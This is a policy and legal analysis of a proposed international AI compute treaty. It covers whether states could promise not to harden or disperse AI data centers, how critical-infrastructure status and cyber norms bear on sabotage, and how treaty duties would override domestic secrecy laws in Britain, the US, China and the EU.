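The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, one of their own precedents, suggest how much burial would matter. Israel bombed many of the sites in June, and nine days later the United States joined in, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow. The plant is deep inside a mountain, so American aircraft used very heavy bombs designed for such targets. Burial greatly reduced the number of countries that could hope to destroy Fordow, though it did not make the plant immune. If both the United States and China buried their AI data centers, the country with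 the better bombs would keep more of its power to enforce the treaty.

### Which measures would count as hardening?

A narrow promise not to harden data centers would ban only structures and weapons that protect a site from a military strike, while a broad one would ban anything that made sabotage harder. The table applies both versions to the measures an operator might take.

| Measure | Main threat | Narrow promise | Broad promise |
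|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power | Grid failure | Allowed | Breach: the site could outlast an attack on its power plant |
| Flood and fire protection | Weather and accidents | Allowed | Mostly allowed, though it also limits damage from a strike |
| Fences, guards and staff checks | Thieves, spies and disloyal staff | Allowed | Breach: they obstruct human saboteurs |
| Cyber defense | Criminals and foreign hackers | Allowed | Breach: it obstructs the attacks MAIM relies on most |
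| Drone nets, jammers and short-range guns | Small drones | Allowed within agreed limits | Breach |
| Blast walls at ground level | Vehicle bombs and near misses | Allowed within agreed limits | Breach |
| Missile defenses for the site | Missiles and aircraft | Breach | Breach |
| Burial or thick overhead armor | Bombs and missiles | Breach | Breach |

A broad promise not to harden data centers is unworkable because it would forbid the generators, guards and network security that British, European and Australian rules expect operators to have in some form. A government that signed it would have to order operators that serve hospitals to make their services less reliable.

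Hendrycks and colleagues don't ask for this. The fortifications they discuss are mainly underground sites. They want AI developers to protect their models much better, so that terrorists cannot steal them, but they also want states to get better at sabotaging each other through cyberattacks. They remark that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in a phone or a messaging app. A developer that followed their security advice would fix many of the weaknesses that their deterrence depends on. An intelligence agency might still get in where a terrorist could not, but that advantage would probably shrink as security improved. Rivals would then have to rely more on physical attacks, which are more escalatory.

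Drone defenses and blast walls leave more room for compromise. A drone that landed near the Bahrain site damaged it, and a solid wall might have reduced the damage. Neither a wall nor an anti-drone net would stop a cruise missile from hitting the roof. Hendrycks and colleagues think that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, which both China and the United States have worked on for years. If they are right, the two countries could let each other guard against drones and truck bombs while giving up almost none of their ability to destroy each other's data centers.

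A buried data center would also remain vulnerable to attack. Data centers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a buried site the size of Colossus 2 would still have to release more than a gigawatt of heat above ground. An attacker could shut it down by destroying the cooling towers or substation, leaving the chips intact. Negotiators might therefore let an owner armor the data hall, provided that the cooling equipment stayed in the open. The chips would survive a terrorist attack, and treaty partners could still shut the site down. But the owner could not guarantee continuous service, so this arrangement would suit a training site better than one that hospitals use.

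### Can a treaty partner check where protection ends?

Inspectors could not verify a promise that allowed protection from criminals but banned protection from states, though governments might prefer one. Background checks catch both thieves and foreign agents, and software updates keep out both ransomware gangs and intelligence services. To judge whether a site's cyber defenses were too strong, an inspector would have to look for weaknesses in them, which no operator would tolerate. The promise should therefore not cover cyber defense.

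Physical features are easier to check than motives. Negotiators faced a similar problem under the ABM Treaty, which banned nationwide defenses against long-range missiles but not defenses against shorter-range ones. In 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics signed agreements to distinguish permitted defenses from banned ones. The agreements prohibited testing a permitted system against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or had a range above 3,500 kilometers. They are evidence that negotiators could draw such a line, but they never took effect, so we don't know whether it would have worked.

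For a data center, the equivalent might be a maximum thickness of concrete or earth above the computers and a ban on weapons that can shoot down missiles. Inspectors could measure a roof while builders were pouring it. Excavating space for a buried data center would take years and produce a great deal of rock, which satellites can see. Western governments exposed the Fordow plant in 2009, before it was operating. A treaty partner would probably have time to object well before the data center started running.

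Existing underground spaces would complicate a promise not to harden data centers. Commercial data centers already operate in former mines and bunkers in several countries, because the space is cool and secure. A treaty could exempt existing sites up to a declared capacity, but their owners would need permission to fill them with AI chips. A state could also use an old mine to avoid digging that satellites would notice, so negotiators would want a list of large underground spaces as well as a list of data centers.

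### Many sites or few

Spreading capacity across distant sites can protect a data center's customers without hardening any building. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* presents the Gulf attacks as showing the limits of redundancy within one region. Operators with a duty to keep services running have good reason to want spare sites farther apart, but the MIRI draft's rules call for consolidation.

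The seriousness of the conflict depends on the size of the dispersed sites. If the UAE split its 5 gigawatts among 20 sites of 250 megawatts, each could still run roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents after allowing for cooling, about 20 times the 10,000 at which Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be very useful. Inspectors could monitor 20 sites. To get every site below 10,000, the country would need around 400 to 500 of them, and continuous monitoring would then require a very large number of inspectors. A treaty could allow the first plan and forbid the second by setting a minimum size for declared sites instead of a maximum number.

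Dispersal would still make enforcement harder. An attacker who wanted to stop a project would have to disable most of the 20 sites, and the fighting would be more likely to spread. Limiting the network links between sites would help, because it would be harder to use all the sites for one training run. These limits need not stop a bank from keeping copies of its records at several sites.

Separating ordinary computing from AI computing removes much of the apparent conflict. The permanent loss AWS reported in September was of data, and customers can protect data by storing copies on ordinary servers, which the draft does not restrict. Under Article V, parties should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. A country could therefore put hospital records and payment systems in several strongly built data centers while leaving its AI chips in a few exposed ones.

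This separation would not help services that need AI chips all the time, such as a hospital that uses AI to read scans. They would need spare chips at a second location, and because the draft requires 14 days' notice for transfers, it would be risky to move the spares there only after the first site fails. The operator could install them in advance, declare them, and keep them switched off under monitoring. But idle chips are expensive, and an owner would be tempted to ask permission to use them.

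### Does critical status forbid sabotage?

Governments have already made a nonbinding agreement not to attack one another's critical infrastructure by computer. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, adopted 11 voluntary norms for behavior in cyberspace, and the General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its use to provide services to the public. Under another, they should protect their own critical infrastructure from such threats.

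A later UN group confirmed in 2021 that each state decides which infrastructure is critical. Britain's decision of September 2024 therefore gave it grounds to say that the norm covers its data centers, including those that only train AI models, though the government did not emphasize this effect at the time.

Some steps of the MAIM ladder would breach this norm more clearly than others. Spying alone would not breach it, because copying messages damages nothing. It is less clear whether secretly spoiling a training run would. That could waste months of work without interrupting any public service, and lawyers could argue about whether corrupted model weights are damaged infrastructure. An open cyberattack on a power plant would be the clearest breach, since the plant probably supplies homes as well as chips. The norm covers only cyber activity, so missile strikes fall under other international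 law on the use of force.

An attacker would reply that it acted in self-defense and so did not violate its international obligations. Article XII takes this position, citing Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and arguing that AI may require states to act before then. Many governments accept that a state may respond to an attack that is about to happen. Training a model is much less immediate a threat, and few would accept the claim without a treaty behind it. Parties to the draft would have agreed in advance to tolerate such actions, but Article XII would also permit attacks on countries that had made no such agreement.

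The draft's possible first stage includes the narrower no-first-use pledge on AI-driven cyberattacks, which names power grids but not data centers. Together with Article XII, it would let a party use AI to hack the chips at an illegal project but apparently not to black out the grid that supplies them. This distinction is sensible because it steers attackers away from the method that would hurt the most bystanders. If governments added data centers to the pledge, as their new status as critical infrastructure might suggest, they would need an exception for Article XII.

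A civilian label gives a data center only limited protection in wartime. The laws of war let a state attack an object that makes an effective contribution to its enemy's military action, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Iran tried to meet the first of these conditions with its stated reason for striking Amazon. Balents (2026) argues that the industry can no longer call itself neutral once its computers do militarily significant work. An attacker could make that argument about a data center that rents one hall to an army and another to a bank, which puts the bank at risk too.

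Under Article XII, attackers should minimize harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Consolidation would make this harder, because more services would share each building. A government could also abuse critical status by giving it to every AI laboratory in the country and then denouncing any interference as an attack on essential services. The treaty could remove the incentive to do this by basing protection on a site's actual use rather than its official label. To put a data center off limits, a state would declare that the site runs hospital or payment systems and let inspectors confirm that it trains no large models. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections for much the same reason, to keep states from sabotaging data centers that only run everyday AI services.

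## Which rule prevails when a domestic security law and a treaty conflict?

Suppose Britain ratifies a treaty that requires it to list its AI chips, but keeps laws that make some of that information secret. An official who sent the list might commit a crime, but Britain would break the treaty if it withheld the list. Under international law, the treaty prevails, and a country cannot use its own secrecy law to justify breaking it. In a British court, domestic law prevails until Parliament changes it. In an American court, it depends on the type of treaty and on which rule is newer.

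Governments faced the same problem when they agreed to chemical and nuclear inspections, and they usually solved it by passing statutes that overrode secrecy laws. But these statutes give inspectors only what the treaty requires, and many treaties let states hold some things back for security reasons.

### Between states, the treaty prevails

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, agreed in 1969, contains the main rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not use its internal law to justify a failure to perform. A treaty requiring Britain to share the information in Ofcom's register with its partners would therefore bind Britain even if Ofcom had no legal power to send the register abroad.

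Article 46 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* contains the only exception to Article 27. It covers a state that consented to a treaty in breach of its own rules on who may make treaties. The breach must have been "manifest" and the rule "of fundamental importance". A law that makes data center locations secret would not qualify, because it limits what officials may disclose rather than who may commit the state to a treaty.

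Governments seldom succeed in having a treaty declared invalid, even when they rely on a domestic rule about who can approve treaties. Nigeria told the International Court of Justice that a 1975 boundary declaration signed by its head of state was invalid because its ruling military council had never approved it. The court rejected the argument in 2002 because heads of state normally have authority to make treaties, and other governments have no general duty to keep track of a neighbor's constitutional law.

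China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Both countries would therefore face much the same rule.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that moved AI chips into a secret bunker during this period would probably breach that rule, even though it did not yet have to declare them.

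### In Britain, nothing changes until Parliament legislates

British ministers can negotiate and sign a treaty without an act of Parliament. Before they ratify it, they must normally lay it before both houses for 21 sitting days, as UK Parliament's *Treaty* explains. If the House of Commons objects, ministers can give their reasons and start another 21-day period. The Commons can keep blocking ratification by objecting each time, while the House of Lords can only delay it.

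In the UK, ratifying a treaty does not by itself put any duty on a data center operator. UK Parliament's *Ministerial statement relating to a bill implementing the treaty (House of Commons)* explains that treaties "do not form an integral part of UK domestic law". A speech published by the UK Supreme Court (2017) quotes the court's account of this "dualist theory", in which international and domestic law operate in separate spheres. The separation prevents ministers from bypassing Parliament by signing a treaty to create crimes or cancel secrecy laws.

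A recent case shows how little effect an unincorporated treaty can have in court. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, challenged the government's decision to keep allowing exports of some F-35 fighter parts that might reach Israel. It relied on the Geneva Conventions, the Genocide Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty. In June 2025 the High Court held that it could not decide the treaty points without a sufficient "domestic foothold", meaning a question of domestic law that the court can answer only by looking at the treaty, according to a summary from the American Society of International Law. Three Court of Appeal judges refused permission to appeal that November, according to the court's press summary, *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025).

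Academic lawyers disagree about how firm the rule is. *The Dualist System of the English Constitution and the Victorian Acquis* (Bjorge, 2017) pointed out that the Supreme Court had once left open whether some treaty obligations might take effect without an act of Parliament. The courts have since moved away from that possibility. *R (Al-Haq) v Business and Trade Secretary* (Tan, 2025) cites a later Supreme Court judgment that called it "unconstitutional" for a domestic court to find the government in breach of an unincorporated treaty. A campaign group that asked an English court to make Ofcom send data to an AI treaty body would therefore very probably lose, unless an act created a duty the court could enforce.

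### American and Chinese courts

The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning it takes effect as domestic law without a further statute. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of about 50 Mexican citizens because police had not told them they could contact their consulate. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the treaties behind this order did not make it binding on state courts. Texas executed José Medellín that August. The following January, the international court found that the United States had breached its obligations under international law, even though Texas had followed American law.

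If a self-executing treaty appears to conflict with a federal statute, American courts try to read the two consistently. If they can't, the newer one prevails. A self-executing AI treaty could therefore override the 2002 law that protects information that companies volunteer about critical infrastructure, but Congress could later restore that protection and leave the country in breach of the treaty. In practice, though, an AI treaty would need a statute. A treaty that requires criminal penalties generally depends on Congress to create them. No treaty can override the Constitution, including its limits on searches.

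The United States breached the Chemical Weapons Convention because it legislated too late. It ratified the treaty in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing act until October 1998, so it could not deliver its declaration about the chemical industry on time. The MIRI draft would give states only 120 days to register and consolidate their chips. A government that ratified first and legislated afterwards would probably miss that deadline, which is a good argument for Britain's usual practice of passing the legislation first.

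China's constitution has no general rule on whether treaties rank above statutes. Its Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits the state to carry out its treaties, provided that doing so does not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. Chinese officials could cite that condition to refuse an inspection required by any treaty, but Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would bar China from using it to justify the refusal to its treaty partner.

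### What the European Union leaves to its members

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Another EU treaty provision lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. EU institutions would therefore struggle to compile a declaration of military AI sites on their own.

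The reservation has limits. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by labeling a measure national security. The court applied EU law to rules requiring telecoms companies to give data to intelligence agencies, because the rules imposed duties on the companies. A government that called its whole data center sector a security matter could expect a similar ruling.

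The reservation also only divides power between the EU and its members. France could use it against the European Commission but not against China, if France had promised China a declaration. An AI treaty would probably need both the EU and its members as parties, since each controls part of the subject. Nuclear inspections worked that way when Britain was a member. Its first Additional Protocol with the IAEA had the European Atomic Energy Community as a third party. Britain signed a replacement in 2018 as it prepared to leave, and the new protocol took effect on 31 December 2020, according to ONR's *Additional protocol with the IAEA*. (ONR is the Office for Nuclear Regulation.)

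### How statutes removed earlier conflicts

Parliament has opened British sites to foreign inspectors several times. A 1978 act lets IAEA inspectors enter nuclear facilities, and the *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991* gave similar access under an agreement on conventional forces in Europe. Two later acts are the most useful models for AI because they also deal with private companies' secrets.

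The UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets a minister demand any information needed for the Chemical Weapons Convention. For an inspection, the minister issues a document that names the inspectors and describes the area to be inspected. Police may use reasonable force to help the inspectors. No one, including the company being inspected, can ask a court to stop or delay the inspection. The inspectors get most of a diplomat's legal immunities.

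The UK's *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* deals with secrecy more directly. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation demands information that the Additional Protocol requires, the recipient must supply it despite any duty of secrecy, "whether imposed by statute or otherwise". That phrase covers both security laws and nondisclosure agreements. People may also volunteer such information without breaking a secrecy duty if they have reasonable cause to believe that the protocol requires it. In its explanatory notes to the Act, the government expected companies to cooperate voluntarily, and justified the criminal penalties as a way to keep Britain's promise if a company did not.

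In return, both acts protect what companies reveal. Anyone who discloses information about a particular business outside the permitted purposes can go to prison for up to two years. Those purposes include carrying out the treaty and, in both acts, "ensuring the security of the United Kingdom". The acts therefore allow information to be shared for national security, which freedom-of-information law treats as a reason to withhold it.

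The US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* protects owners much more. A company may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant. For a challenge inspection, it must be a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. If inspectors leak a trade secret, the owner can sue the US government, which may then impose sanctions on those responsible. Officials who leak confidential business information face up to five years in prison.

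| | UK chemical act (1996) | UK nuclear act (2000) | US chemical act (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What lets inspectors in** | A minister's written authorization | The act itself, within the protocol's limits | Federal authorization, plus the owner's consent or a warrant |
| **Other secrecy duties** | Do not prevent disclosure for treaty purposes | Do not prevent disclosure for treaty purposes | Confidential business data is exempt from public requests but can go to the treaty body |
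| **Penalty for obstruction** | A fine | A fine | Up to $25,000 a day in 1998 figures, and up to a year in prison |
| **Penalty for leaking** | Up to 2 years in prison | Up to 2 years in prison | Up to 5 years in prison |
| **Security limit on inspections** | Only what the convention allows | Only what the protocol allows | The president may refuse any inspection |

Two provisions of the American act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention conflict with the convention itself. The first, which remains in the US Code, lets the president deny an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives its members no general right to refuse one. The second bans sending samples abroad for analysis, although the convention provides for analysis at approved laboratories in other countries. A president who used either provision would obey American law but could put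 the country in breach of the convention.

The British system has worked without much trouble. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero collects information from about 350 organizations a year and sends the declarations through a secure online system, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Inspectors visited five times in 2025, including twice to Porton Down, the government's defense laboratory, and left no unresolved issues. The public can see how many sites declared each class of chemical, but not the sites' names. But these were routine inspections, mostly of industrial plants, and five visits a year are a much smaller burden than permanent monitoring of every large AI data center.

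### What a British compute act would have to change

To carry out a treaty like the MIRI draft, Parliament could copy much of the 1996 and 2000 acts. It would have to make at least these changes:

1. Owners of covered chip clusters would have to identify themselves. The nuclear act allows regulations of this kind. Ofcom's planned register would miss most small clusters.
2. The act would have to override statutory secrecy, confidentiality contracts and the purpose limits in clause 18 of the cybersecurity bill. It would also need to permit transfers to China or an international body, whatever ministers had promised about sharing only with allies.
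3. Foreign inspectors would need a right of entry, immunities, and exemptions from any other law that kept them out. The nuclear act amended two older statutes that barred people from atomic sites.
4. Monitoring devices would need protection between visits. The chemical act already makes it an offense to interfere with equipment that inspectors leave behind. Under UK Parliament's text of the cybersecurity bill as introduced, clause 44 gives priority to ministers' national security directions, so the new act would have to settle what happens if a minister ordered a device's removal.
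5. An operator that switched off chips on the treaty body's orders would need a defense against any claim that it had failed to keep its service running.
6. Engineers who reported violations to inspectors would need an exception from the criminal law on official secrets and foreign powers.
7. The act would have to apply to government sites. The chemical act binds the Crown, meaning the government itself. The Crown cannot commit a crime under it, but a court can declare its conduct unlawful.

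Parliament would also have to reconsider the penalties. Even the American maximum of $25,000 a day is only about $9 million a year, or 0.03 percent of the estimated cost of Colossus 2. A company racing to build a more powerful model might treat that as a minor expense. In serious cases, British courts can impose unlimited fines for obstruction, but prison for directors would probably be a stronger deterrent.

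The chemical act lets ministers amend it by order when the convention changes, subject to Parliament's approval. An AI act would need that power more, because the treaty's chip threshold might fall every few years. The power would also be more contentious, since each reduction would extend the act to thousands of owners who had no part in the original debate.

### A treaty that already reaches data centers

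The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public a right to environmental information that public authorities hold. This includes information on energy, noise and emissions, so the right can extend to a data center's power use or generator tests once a regulator or local council has the figures. Britain, the EU and most European countries are parties, but the United States and China are not.

Under the convention, an authority may refuse a request if disclosure would adversely affect international relations, national defense or public security. It must interpret these grounds narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Britain applies the exception through regulation 12(5)(a) of its Environmental Information Regulations 2004. An official must show that disclosure *would* cause harm, then decide whether the harm outweighs the benefit of disclosure. As under the Freedom of Information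 Act, a minister's certificate can settle the national security question unless someone successfully appeals.

Ofcom refused to release the grid references of mobile phone masts, partly because some masts served the police and emergency services and the list might help criminals. A tribunal accepted the risk to public safety but found a stronger public interest in disclosure. The case went on to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2011 that an authority may combine the interests behind several exceptions before weighing them against disclosure. A data center's security and its owner's commercial interests might therefore justify secrecy together even if neither would alone.

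An AI treaty could conflict with Aarhus if it required Britain to keep declared power figures confidential and a resident then asked Ofcom for them. A secrecy clause in the new act might not be enough, because the 2004 regulations override other laws that would prevent disclosure. Parliament could expressly exclude the figures from the regulations, but Britain would still owe its Aarhus duties to the other parties. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, a later treaty does not reduce what a state owes to countries that joined only the earlier one.

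Britain could probably defend a refusal to release a partner's declaration under the international relations exception, since disclosure would damage relations. It would have more trouble defending a blanket refusal to release figures about its own sites. Negotiators could reduce the problem by making only the treaty documents confidential, so that the public kept any existing right to the same facts from other records.

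### What Europe collects and what it publishes

EU law also requires data centers to report their energy use. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive applies to sites whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, half of Britain's general threshold in the cybersecurity bill. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, that is about 590 H100-equivalents. Owners report floor area, installed power, energy and water use, waste heat and data traffic, among other things, but they do not have to report how many AI chips they have.

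The directive tells owners to make this information public, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. The European Commission also runs a database of the reports. Government officials can see what a single data center consumes, but the Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole. Commission rules from 2024 treat the figures for individual sites in the database as confidential because of the owners' commercial interests.

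This arrangement resembles a confidential treaty declaration with public statistics, and shows that operators can fill in such a form every year. But a rule that makes every site's figures a commercial secret is hard to reconcile with the Aarhus Convention, which requires a narrow reading of each exception. The risk of attack is also a weak justification for the rule, since its stated basis is commercial harm.

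Data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection do not have to report, but a commercial site cannot avoid reporting by renting one room to an army. Many eligible sites failed to report in the first round, in 2024. Missing reports make energy statistics less accurate, but officials can still estimate the total. Under the MIRI draft, one missing site could hide a banned training run. A site just below the EU's reporting threshold could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days.

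### Would a security exception empty an AI treaty?

A treaty with a broad enough security exception would leave each state free to decide whether to comply. Under world trade law, for example, a government may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, such as war. The United States has long argued that only the government concerned can judge whether this exception applies. A World Trade Organization panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, and held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the government was acting in good faith.

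Security claims are easier to review in trade than in AI. A trade panel can confirm from public facts that two countries are close to war, but a reviewer might have to learn a military secret to judge whether a data center really holds one.

The US president's power to refuse chemical inspections is a worse model for AI than the Aarhus exception, because the president decides alone, can exclude a whole site, and does not have to offer inspectors another way to answer their question. The power has done little visible harm to the chemical convention, partly because challenge inspections have remained a last resort. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring, so a similar power would matter as soon as their treaty took effect.

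States would still insist on an exception. No government can list in advance every secret that a future inspection might expose, and intelligence agencies will assume that some inspectors are spies. Leaders also need votes at home to ratify a treaty. In the United States, that means two-thirds of the Senate, which in 1997 made a ban on sending samples abroad a condition of its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

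Britain found a narrower solution for nuclear inspections. Like the United States, it could choose which of the Additional Protocol's measures to accept. According to ONR, it accepted those that would help the IAEA detect secret work in countries without nuclear weapons, or make inspections in Britain more effective or efficient. It also agreed to let inspectors visit any location if it gave information about activities there. Other governments could see these commitments before the protocol took effect. But as in the American case, the protocol was not meant to limit Britain's own weapons.

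A state might instead sign an AI treaty and attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some of the state's duties under the treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* forbids reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. If only a few states negotiated the treaty and each joined on condition that all of them would apply it in full, the reservation would need every party's acceptance. A reservation also works in both directions, so if the United States excluded its military data centers and China accepted this, China could keep American inspectors out of its own.

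An exception in a domestic statute, like the president's power in the 1998 act, avoids those rules because it does not change the treaty. Other governments would have to accept the refusal, protest, or pass similar laws.
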